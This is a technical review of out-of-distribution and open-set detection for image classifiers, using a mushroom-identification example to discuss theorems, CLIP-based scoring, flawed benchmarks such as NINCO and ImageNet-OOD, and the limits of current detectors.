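The differences between the known classes are (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Any combination of these has a greenness of zero, so the semantic space covers only redness and funnel shape. In that space, the death cap and the penny bun are both at (0, 0). A linear classifier trained on the three known species gives greenness no weight, so it labels death caps "penny bun" just as confidently as it labels real penny buns. A score based on the classifier's output distinguishes the two species no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

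The proof assumes that each class follows a spherical Gaussian distribution with the same variance, that the known classes are equally common, and that the classifier is linear. In a simulation with four known classes and four features, only two of the features separated the known classes. When the new class differed from them only in the other two features, the AUROC of MSP was about 51%. It was 79–80% when the new class lay midway between two known classes in the semantic space.

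Long and colleagues propose to test detectors only on "tractable" new classes, meaning those at least a chosen distance from every known class in the semantic space. A detector can still fail on these classes. An unlisted mushroom at (2, 0, 0) is as far from the fly agaric as the fly agaric is from the penny bun, but its extra redness makes the classifier assign an even higher probability to fly agaric. The simulations included only new classes that lay between known ones, where MSP works best.

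#### Dogs with and without breeds

To test the idea on real images, Long and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on 100 dog breeds from ImageNet. They trained another on the same dogs under the single label "dog", together with 99 non-dog classes. The table gives the AUROC of MSP.

| Labels in training | Test | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 breeds | The 100 training breeds against 26 other breeds | 73.2 |
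| "Dog" and 99 other classes | The same dogs | 50.8 |
| "Dog" and 99 other classes | The 99 other classes against 20 new ones | 82.4 |

When all dogs shared one label, none of the ten detection methods scored above 52.3% on the second test. One of these methods, KNN, uses the network's internal features, so the network seems to have discarded the differences between breeds before its last layer.

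The experiment shows clearly that the label list affects which features a network learns, but it is a less convincing example of a missed new class. A beagle is a dog, so a classifier with the label "dog" should accept it, and an AUROC of 50% means that the detector does not separate unfamiliar breeds from familiar ones. The green death cap is the dangerous case, because no label on the list is correct and the classifier can't detect the difference.

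Long and colleagues want to define semantic shift by the characteristics of the training data instead of by object classes. Under that definition, the green death cap would no longer count as semantic shift, although labelling it "penny bun" would be just as wrong and dangerous. It seems better to keep the definition based on labels and use the semantic space to predict which new classes a given classifier will miss. The theorem also applies only to detectors that rely on that classifier, so a separate network that records greenness could still detect the death cap.

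### When can detection be learned at all?

A detector that has every feature still has to learn from known classes alone. In learning theory, a task is learnable if some method gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error when it has enough training examples. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is true of OOD detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses a necessary condition, which in simplified notation is

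min R(h) = (1 − π) × min R_in(h) + π × min R_out(h)

Here h is any classifier in the family the method can choose from, π is the share of test pictures that belong to new classes, R_in and R_out are the errors on known and new classes, and R is the overall error. The condition means that a single classifier can achieve the lowest possible error on both known and new classes.

It fails if the classes overlap. Suppose the known class is always red and the new class is red half the time and blue otherwise. Accepting everything red gives no errors on the known class, and rejecting everything gives no errors on the new one, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single rule achieves both. With π = 0.5, accepting red and rejecting blue gives an error of 25%, compared with 50% for rejecting everything. With π = 0.9, the first rule gives 45% and the second 10%, so rejecting everything is better.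 The training pictures are all red in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine which rule is better.

Even without overlap, the family of classifiers must be large enough. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves that, in one setting, it must include every possible way of sorting the inputs, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Suppose the possible inputs are red, brown and green, and the training pictures are all red. If no classifier in the family accepts red alone, the learner must also accept brown or green, and the new class may turn out to be whichever colour it accepts. With the full family, it can accept red and reject the rest. It never needs the classifier that rejects everything, because there is always at least one known class to accept.

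These results are discouraging because practical networks can't represent every possible sorting of images. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" and note that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one number of training examples that is enough for every case the theory covers, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the case. Suppose known species can have any finite number of colour patterns, and the detector accepts only patterns it saw in training. No fixed number of pictures is enough for every species, because another species could have far more patterns. But for any one species, enough pictures will show nearly all of its patterns. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results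 become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they provide learning methods for the cases where detection is learnable.

### Class names supplied at test time

The vision-language model CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text, which may well have included death caps. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) still treats a death cap as new until the user adds "death cap" to the list of classes.

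Their method, maximum concept matching (MCM), needs only the names. CLIP turns each name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a penny bun" and then computes the similarity sᵢ(x) between that sentence and the picture x. The score is the largest softmax probability:

S_MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ(x)/τ) / [exp(s₁(x)/τ) + … + exp(s_K(x)/τ)]

K is the number of names, and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly softmax magnifies differences. Ming and colleagues mostly set τ to 1.

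Suppose a dark photograph of a chanterelle and a photograph of a death cap have these similarities to the three names.

| | Chanterelle | Fly agaric | Penny bun | Highest similarity | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark chanterelle | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.350 |
| Death cap | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.337 |

Both pictures have the same highest similarity, so that score can't separate them. MCM separates them because the chanterelle matches one name much better than the others, while the death cap matches all three about equally. A threshold of 0.345 accepts the chanterelle and flags the death cap.

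The scores are close together because the lowest possible score with three names is 1/3. With four names it is 1/4, and both the chanterelle and a correctly matched death cap might score only about 0.26, so a user who adds a name must reset the threshold. In Ming and colleagues' example with 100 names, the threshold was about 0.011.

With a high enough temperature, softmax provably gives an FPR95 no higher than raw similarity does, provided that pictures from new classes match all the class names except the best one about equally well. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, softmax reduced the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%. The proof only compares these two scores and doesn't guarantee that either will reject a lookalike.

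With about 196 car models as the known classes, MCM's average FPR95 was only 0.08%, but the new images were nature photographs, scenes and textures. This result is little evidence of whether MCM would detect a car model outside the known classes. Ming and colleagues also ran a harder test with ten known classes and twenty similar new ones, such as dogs and wolves, and FPR95 was 5.0%.

#### Where CLIP's knowledge runs out

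CLIP's broad training helps less with unusual kinds of images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call this problem zero-shot shift and study it with satellite images and close-ups of textures. CLIP, given only the class names, was very poor at separating known textures from new ones. A ResNet-18 trained on the known textures did much better.

Their remedy, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities of three classifiers: an ordinary network trained on the known classes, CLIP with class names, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features. For the death cap, suppose they give "fly agaric" 93%, 67% and 50%. The average is 70%, so a threshold of 90% would flag the picture, although the ordinary network alone would have accepted it. The method works if the three classifiers disagree more about new classes than about known ones. It also loses CLIP's main convenience, which is that the developer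 doesn't need labelled training pictures.

### When no option is correct

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, ask whether models with such broad training still have an open-set problem. They tested CLIP and five similar classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, showing each picture once with all 1,000 class names to choose from and once with the correct name removed. In the second case, any name the model chose was wrong.

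With the full list, CLIP named 62.1% of the pictures correctly. A threshold that kept 95% of those correct answers also accepted about 34,300 of the 50,000 answers from the second round, so only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct. Under the strictest requirement, that 95% of accepted answers be correct, CLIP could keep only 3.4% of its correct answers. LanguageBind, the best of the six, reached 58.4% where CLIP had 46.2%, and 11.1% where CLIP had 3.4%.

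The test is severe in two ways. ImageNet contains many similar classes, including 126 related to dogs, so removing one breed from the list leaves plenty of plausible wrong answers. Pictures with no correct answer on the list also make up half of the test. If they made up only 10%, about 89% of CLIP's accepted answers would be correct, ignoring listed objects that it misnames. But it would still accept 69 of every 100 unlisted objects, and that rate is the one that matters to someone trying to identify a death cap when the list doesn't include it.

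When Miller and colleagues added related classes to the list of names, they found that the models became worse both at naming the known classes and at rejecting the rest. Listing every noun in the dictionary would therefore create new mistakes. Adding one name for a deadly lookalike would still be worthwhile, because catching death caps matters more than avoiding a few extra misnamed chanterelles.

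They also gave the models decoys alongside the class names. The decoys were either random strings, such as "braxl", or random points in the space where the models compare pictures with text. If a picture matches a decoy better than any class name, the system labels it "unknown". The table shows two of the results with 2,500 decoys.

| Model and decoys | Wrong names when no option is correct, of 50,000 | Accuracy with the full list |
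|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, none | 50,000 | 76.8% |
| ImageBind, random strings | 22,872 | 68.4% |
| SigLIP, none | 50,000 | 75.7% |
| SigLIP, random points | 2,258 | 21.1% |

SigLIP's decoys removed nearly all the wrong names but also caught most of the pictures it would otherwise have named correctly. For some models, the decoys mainly caught low-confidence errors, which a threshold would have caught anyway. Miller and colleagues found none of their remedies reliable enough for safety-critical use.

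A model that answers questions in words faces the same problem when a user shows it a photo of a death cap and asks, "Is this a chanterelle, a fly agaric or a penny bun?" The correct answer is "none of these". A fair test would copy Miller and colleagues' design and ask each question both with and without the correct option, because a model that always answered "none of these" would get a perfect score if the correct option were always missing. If the user instead asks, "What is this?", the question provides no list of classes from which the death cap could be missing. Lin and colleagues raised this difficulty.

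## Do existing detectors respond to new classes or to changed appearance?

Existing detectors respond to both, and we can't tell from the older benchmarks how much each contributes. If the new classes come from a different dataset than the known ones, the images also differ in camera, resolution and style, and a detector can get a near-perfect score by responding to any of these differences. When researchers keep appearance roughly constant, detectors still identify new classes better than chance, but newer methods then have almost no advantage over the maximum softmax probability (MSP), at least on ordinary convolutional networks.

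### Four groups of test pictures

Suppose all the training pictures show mushrooms in autumn woods. Test pictures can differ from them in species, appearance, both or neither.

| | Autumn wood, as in training | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Listed species | Chanterelle in a wood | Chanterelle in snow |
| Unlisted species | Death cap in a wood | Death cap in snow |

Suppose one detector responds only to snow and another only to species. A benchmark that takes its known and new classes from different datasets usually compares pictures like the chanterelle in a wood with pictures like the death cap in snow. On these pictures, both detectors get an AUROC of 1. If the chanterelles are in snow and the death caps are in a wood, the species detector still gets 1 but the snow detector gets 0. If both species are in a wood, the snow detector gets 0.5.

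Ahmed and Courville's pixel detector exploited this weakness in tests on CIFAR-10. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives an even more extreme example with a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The paper's appearance score uses only the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel over the whole picture, which discards the position of every stroke. A mixture of three Gaussians is fitted to these numbers for the training pictures. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

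| New-class images | MSP | Appearance score |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in various typefaces | 43.09 | 0.78 |
| Clothing | 2.54 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 7.05 | 0.00 |
| Photographs of scenes | 9.92 | 0.00 |

A score with almost no information about shape therefore solves the test, although shape is what separates a digit from a letter.

Some detectors also had advance information about the test images. According to Hsu and colleagues, ODIN was tuned separately for each new-class dataset, using a sample of half known-class and half new-class pictures to choose how strongly to alter the images. *Generalized ODIN* removes this advantage by trying six strengths and keeping the one that most increases the scores of known-class pictures.

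### Known classes among the "new" pictures

A second fault is label overlap, where pictures counted as new show known classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repaired the CIFAR benchmarks by regrouping the test pictures by what they show. They first moved whole classes, such as TinyImageNet's six dog breeds, to the known side, then searched the remaining classes for individual pictures that contained a known object.

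For CIFAR-10, this moved 1,207 of TinyImageNet's 10,000 test pictures, or 12% (the paper's introduction gives a figure of about 15%). For CIFAR-100, it moved 2,502. The table shows the effect on three methods for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, in percent. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about extra images from outside the known classes.

| Method | FPR95, old grouping | FPR95, new grouping | AUROC, old grouping | AUROC, new grouping |
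|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46 | 55.0 | 99.8 | 88.8 |
| Energy score | 1.56 | 50.6 | 99.5 | 90.4 |
| MCD | 0.01 | 68.6 | 99.9 | 88.9 |

A detector that recognizes datasets instead of objects would show this kind of jump in FPR95. The known side now has 11,207 pictures, and the threshold must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. Even if all 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures pass, at least 647 of the 1,207 TinyImageNet pictures on the known side (54%) must pass too. If the detector can't tell these from the rest of TinyImageNet, it will also accept about 54% of the new-class pictures, which is very close to ODIN's 55.0%.

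By the same reasoning, regrouping should lower AUROC only to about 94%, but it fell to around 89% or 90% for all three methods. The two tests probably also differed in some other way, perhaps in how the pictures were resized. The table is good evidence that the old scores were too high, but regrouping may not explain the whole drop.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also proposed a training method for the common case where a developer has labelled pictures of the known classes and a large unlabelled download that mixes known and new classes. The method sorts all the training pictures into 1,000 groups by their features. If one labelled class makes up more than 80% of a group, the method adds the group's unlabelled pictures to that class. It uses the remaining unlabelled pictures for outlier exposure.

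On CIFAR-10, FPR95 averaged 36.2% over six test sets, compared with 50.5% for ordinary outlier exposure, which treats every unlabelled picture as new. The unlabelled pictures came from TinyImageNet, which also supplied one of the six test sets, so part of the gain may come from training on pictures that look like those in the test. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was smaller, from 80.1% to 75.5%.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that grouping wrongly sorts many unlabelled pictures as known or new. It uses two thresholds on the energy score to sort the pictures into known, new and uncertain, and discards the uncertain ones.

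### The NINCO audit

Larger benchmarks had even more overlap. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each test set commonly used with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They excluded unclear cases and counted how many of the remaining pictures showed an object from one of those classes.

| Test set of supposedly new classes | Pictures that show a known class |
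|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
| Bendale and Boult's 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some test images treated as new classes belong to a class the classifier already knows. Fungi are the largest part of Species, but ImageNet has a "mushroom" class, so a classifier that labels a death cap "mushroom" is right. Other images do show a new class but also contain something familiar, such as a table knife beside a plate.

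These pictures make good detectors score worse. If 57% of the supposedly new pictures show known objects and a perfect detector accepts 95% of those, its reported FPR95 is 54%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, for one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained a known object. Cleaning the test set also improved the results for the Mahalanobis distance more than those for MSP. The ImageNet results of Vaze and colleagues on the Semantic Shift Benchmark are therefore probably too low, though their bird results come from a different part of the benchmark.

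Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace the faulty sets. It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They checked every picture themselves and removed any that showed even part of a known object, as well as doubtful cases.

#### Results on clean pictures

A vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) was trained first on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection, and then on the 1,000 classes. With this network, the Mahalanobis distance and most other methods that use internal features clearly beat MSP on NINCO. New classes that overlapped with ImageNet-21K did not benefit noticeably more than the others, which suggests that the advantage did not come simply from seeing those classes during the first training.

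The Mahalanobis distance with this transformer was the best detector overall, but with other networks it often did worse than MSP. CLIP, which had only the class names, did clearly worse than the classifiers trained on ImageNet.

An average also doesn't show very poor results on lookalikes. The best detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, 91% of cat-faced spiders, often as barn spiders, and 84% of doughnuts, usually as bagels, though few people would confuse those two. A classifier trained with a "fur seal" label recognized 92% of the fur seals, so the pictures contain enough information to tell the seals apart.

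NINCO comes with 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which should be easy to reject. Methods that do well on photographs often fail on them. With the same transformer, ViM, which combines features and logits, accepted every white image as a known class. With a convolutional network trained only on the 1,000 classes, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. So a detector that is sensitive to some changes in appearance can still miss an extreme one, such as the black image produced by a covered lens.

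### Sketches as a separate test

NINCO removes label overlap, but its images still come from different sources than ImageNet's. The DomainNet test of Hsu and colleagues separates changes in class from changes in style. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) reports that, on this test, sketches of known classes were easier to detect as out-of-distribution than photographs of new classes.

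This suggests that detectors flag a sketch more easily than a new object. But a sketch differs greatly from a photograph, while some of the new classes may closely resemble known ones, so the comparison partly reflects how large each change is. The test also counts flagging a sketch of a known class as a success, though this would be a false alarm in a mushroom app that should recognize a chanterelle in any style.

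The detector that Hsu and colleagues tested builds on their reading of softmax as a conditional probability. It computes each logit as a fraction,

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

where the numerator should behave like the probability that the picture shows class i *and* belongs to a listed class, and the denominator like the probability that it belongs to any listed class. Suppose an ordinary fly agaric has h = 3.6 and g = 0.9, while a death cap has h = 0.4 and g = 0.1. Both logits are 4.0, so softmax can't separate the two pictures, but a detection score that uses h alone can. Nothing in the training data forces the network to divide the logit this way, since it never sees a picture from outside the list. Hsu and colleagues rely on the structure of the fraction to encourage it.

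They also acknowledge that their score generally can't distinguish a known class in a new style from a new class. The picker can tell from a low score that something is unusual, but not whether the cause is the snow or a new species.

### Full-spectrum tests

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* counts known classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution, so flagging them lowers a detector's score. This fits Yang and colleagues' default definition.

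For a network trained on MNIST, the full-spectrum test adds photographed street numbers and digits from another handwriting collection to the images the network should accept as known. It must still reject letters, clothing and photographs. The table gives AUROC in percent with and without the added digits.

| New-class images | MSP, without | MSP, with | Energy, without | Energy, with | SEM, without | SEM, with |
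|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 88.8 | 32.5 | 99.7 | 25.5 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| Clothing | 99.4 | 39.7 | 99.9 | 37.6 | 95.0 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.7 | 52.2 | 99.9 | 51.0 | 94.2 | 69.3 |

With the street-number digits added, the energy score rates a random letter as more familiar than a random digit in about three of four pairs. The letters look much like MNIST even though they are new classes, while the street numbers belong to known classes but look very different from it.

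The test is severe, because the added digits make up 78% of the known pictures. A small network trained only on MNIST probably misreads many street numbers, and a detector meant to catch wrong predictions should reject those. The low scores show that MSP and energy don't respond to class alone, though some of the street numbers may have been rightly rejected.

SEM, the score that the paper introduces, tries to subtract the influence of appearance:

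SEM(x) = log p(features of x) − log p(appearance of x)

The first term uses the network's last features, which contain information about both object and style. The second is the first-layer score that solved the old MNIST test. A picture with an unusual style gets a low value for both, so subtracting one from the other should cancel the effect of style. This assumes that meaning and style are independent, which isn't true of many natural pictures. For example, a mushroom that fruits in winter is more likely than others to appear in snow.

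Subtracting the second term also contributes less to SEM's success than one would expect from the formula. On the digit test, the first term alone reached an average AUROC of 87.3% for letters and clothing, and the subtraction raised it only to 88.5%. The gain was larger for photographs and textures, from 60.8% to 69.7%.

In a medical test from the same paper, the network learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays in one collection, and X-rays from other sources served as the changed known pictures. SEM separated all these X-rays from CT scans with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 11.3% for MSP. Against CIFAR-10 photographs, the Mahalanobis distance got 77.1% but SEM got only 52.5%, close to chance, so subtracting appearance evidently doesn't leave a reliable measure of class.

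### ImageNet-OOD

The most careful attempt to keep appearance constant is *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of 31,807 pictures from 637 classes. William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky took the pictures from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the 1,000 known classes. To avoid label overlap, they removed any class that includes a known class or forms part of one. They also excluded pairs that people can't reliably distinguish in photographs, such as violins and violas.

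They also dropped every living thing, because the label hierarchy is inconsistent for organisms. For instance, it doesn't list "herbivore" as a parent of "cattle". This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out lookalike species, which matter most to a mushroom picker.

They tested nine detection methods on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for eight of the methods. In the first two columns of results, the pictures of known classes are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, they come from ImageNet-R, which shows those classes as drawings, sculptures and the like.

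| Method | New classes from OpenImage-O | New classes from ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

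On OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from another source, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is slightly worse than MSP, and the best method leads by only 0.9 points. The difference between these results can't be attributed to appearance alone, because the two datasets also contain different classes. But we would expect this difference if the newer methods had gained mostly by responding to a picture's source.

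Every method is below 50% in the last column, which means the detectors usually give a higher anomaly score to a known object in an unfamiliar style than to a new object in a familiar one. MSP is the least affected.

#### Matched distances and untrained networks

The most obvious objection to the comparison with sketches is that a drawing may be further from the training pictures than a photograph of a new object. To address this, the researchers measured the distance from each picture to its nearest ImageNet photograph, using a network trained on other images without labels, and compared groups of pictures at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the restyled known classes better than the new classes. This answers the objection, although the match is imperfect because the distance measure itself mixes meaning and appearance.

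Another check ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks hadn't learned any classes, so the detectors should perform at chance, and on ImageNet-OOD they did. However, they tended to score blurred pictures as less familiar than ordinary ones and noisy pictures as more familiar. Some of their response to appearance therefore exists before the network is trained.

#### Where the largest logit gains

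The largest logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at separating known classes from new ones in ImageNet-OOD. But MSP leads by 2.8 points (86.9% against 84.1%) at separating correct predictions from all the others. This seems odd at first, since a picture from a new class should be rejected in both tasks.

The two scores ranked the new-class pictures almost identically. The largest logit does better because it gives higher scores to known-class pictures that the classifier mislabels. Under the narrow definition of OOD detection this is correct, because those pictures do show known classes. But it doesn't help find any more death caps, and it makes the wrong labels harder to catch.

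These results concern convolutional networks trained only on the 1,000 classes, so they don't contradict the success of feature-based methods on NINCO with a transformer pretrained on far more data. But *ImageNet-OOD* points out that results on NINCO can't rule out that those methods benefit from differences in image source. Testing the same methods with the pretrained transformer on both sets would help show whether the model or the image source explains their success.

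### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise an objection that better benchmarks would not resolve. They argue that the usual detectors test either whether the classifier is unsure of the label or whether the picture's features are far from those of the training pictures. Neither is the same as testing whether the picture comes from a new class.

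#### Distance between features

A network trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified these with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. This is the situation in Long and colleagues' theorem, where nothing in training leads the network to learn the features that would reveal the new class.

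To see how far this extends to larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of pictures from both known and new classes, an advantage no real detector has. Even this "oracle" couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. With features from a very large transformer trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences in the same features that a linear one misses.

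Practical methods did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because they use features that don't help separate the new classes. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated a given new-class dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and natural species, so a developer who doesn't know what the new pictures will show can't choose the right combinations in advance.

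#### Uncertainty about the label

A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar picture. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the uncertainty-based scores had AUROCs of only about 60%. In the mushroom app, a basket of chanterelles and penny buns could get a lower score than a death cap.

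The classifier can also make the opposite error and be confident about a new class. One of their examples is the "striped" class from Textures, which the detectors separated from ImageNet no better than chance. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that these pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Some of the confident predictions may have been right, a problem the dog experiment doesn't have.

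#### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies, including outlier exposure. It improved the detection of new classes on most of their benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions for unfamiliar images may also do so for known classes in unfamiliar settings, such as chanterelles in snow.

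Adding an "other" class worked only for objects similar to the training examples of that class. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognized bottles and cans as "other" but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Modelling the known pictures directly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose cap widths in the known class, after rescaling, follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those in the new class have mean 2 and the same spread. A perfect model of the known class flags widths far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 86%. A rule that flags only wide caps reaches 92%, because the new mushrooms are wider on average. The developer can choose that rule only with some knowledge of the new class, which even a perfect model of the known class doesn't provide.

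### How useful is an imperfect flag?

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that their distinction is correct but doesn't make the scores useless. Uncertainty and distance differ from newness, but they often occur with it. MSP's AUROC of about 80% on ImageNet-OOD is well above chance, even with much of the difference in appearance removed. Doctors similarly use fever as a sign of infection, although some fevers have other causes. The oracle is also a demanding standard, because it has examples of the classes the detector is supposed to discover.

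When new classes are rare, most flags are wrong, as in the earlier insect example. Suppose an app receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show new species. If the detector catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (495 pictures), only 14% of its 575 flags are right. The value of the score therefore depends on what the user does with a flag.

This helps a biologist greatly, since checking 575 pictures instead of 10,000 finds four-fifths of the new species. It would be unsuitable for an app that announces "new species discovered" at each flag, because six of seven announcements would be false. For the mushroom picker, the 20 new mushrooms that pass without a warning matter most.

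The second and third rows below repeat the calculation for a detector that responds to appearance. In the second, 1,000 of the known mushrooms are in snow and the detector flags half of them. In the third, the new species look like known ones and the detector misses 98% of them, as the best detector on NINCO did with the fur seals.

| Situation | New pictures flagged | Known pictures flagged | Flags that are right |
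|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Snow on 1,000 known mushrooms | 80 | 945 | 8% |
| New species that closely resemble known ones | 2 | 495 | 0.4% |

In the last case, a flagged picture is *less* likely to show a new species than a picture chosen at random, which has a 1% chance. The reply therefore holds for new classes on average, but it may not hold for a particular lookalike. A developer who knows of a deadly lookalike should collect pictures of it and add it to the label list.

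### Detectors since 2025

Most of the scores above date from 2020 to 2023 and come from the networks of that time, but the repaired test sets are still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, and the OpenOOD library provides the full-spectrum benchmarks. Researchers can now test a new detector on clean labels, on similar-looking new classes and on known classes in other styles.

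Larger networks help, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared networks of many sizes and found that larger networks' features separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD better, but the best practical detector consistently performed below the oracle. Detection scores have also improved unevenly. *TriScore*, from 2026, only matched MSP on four open-set splits.

COOkeD, the 2025 method that averages the predictions of an ordinary classifier and two based on CLIP, partly addresses the problem of missing features. CLIP may have kept information about the colour green even if the mushroom classifier has discarded it. But each of the three classifiers still divides its probability among the species on its list, so all three can assign high probability to the same wrong species.

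Other recent work, such as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), tries to identify the kind of shift instead of giving one score for all kinds. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses streams of images, which offer another way to separate class from appearance. If every picture on a winter day shows snow, the snow no longer distinguishes death caps from chanterelles, and a detector that adjusts to the whole stream can look for other differences. The detector cannot adjust this way when a picker submits only one photograph.
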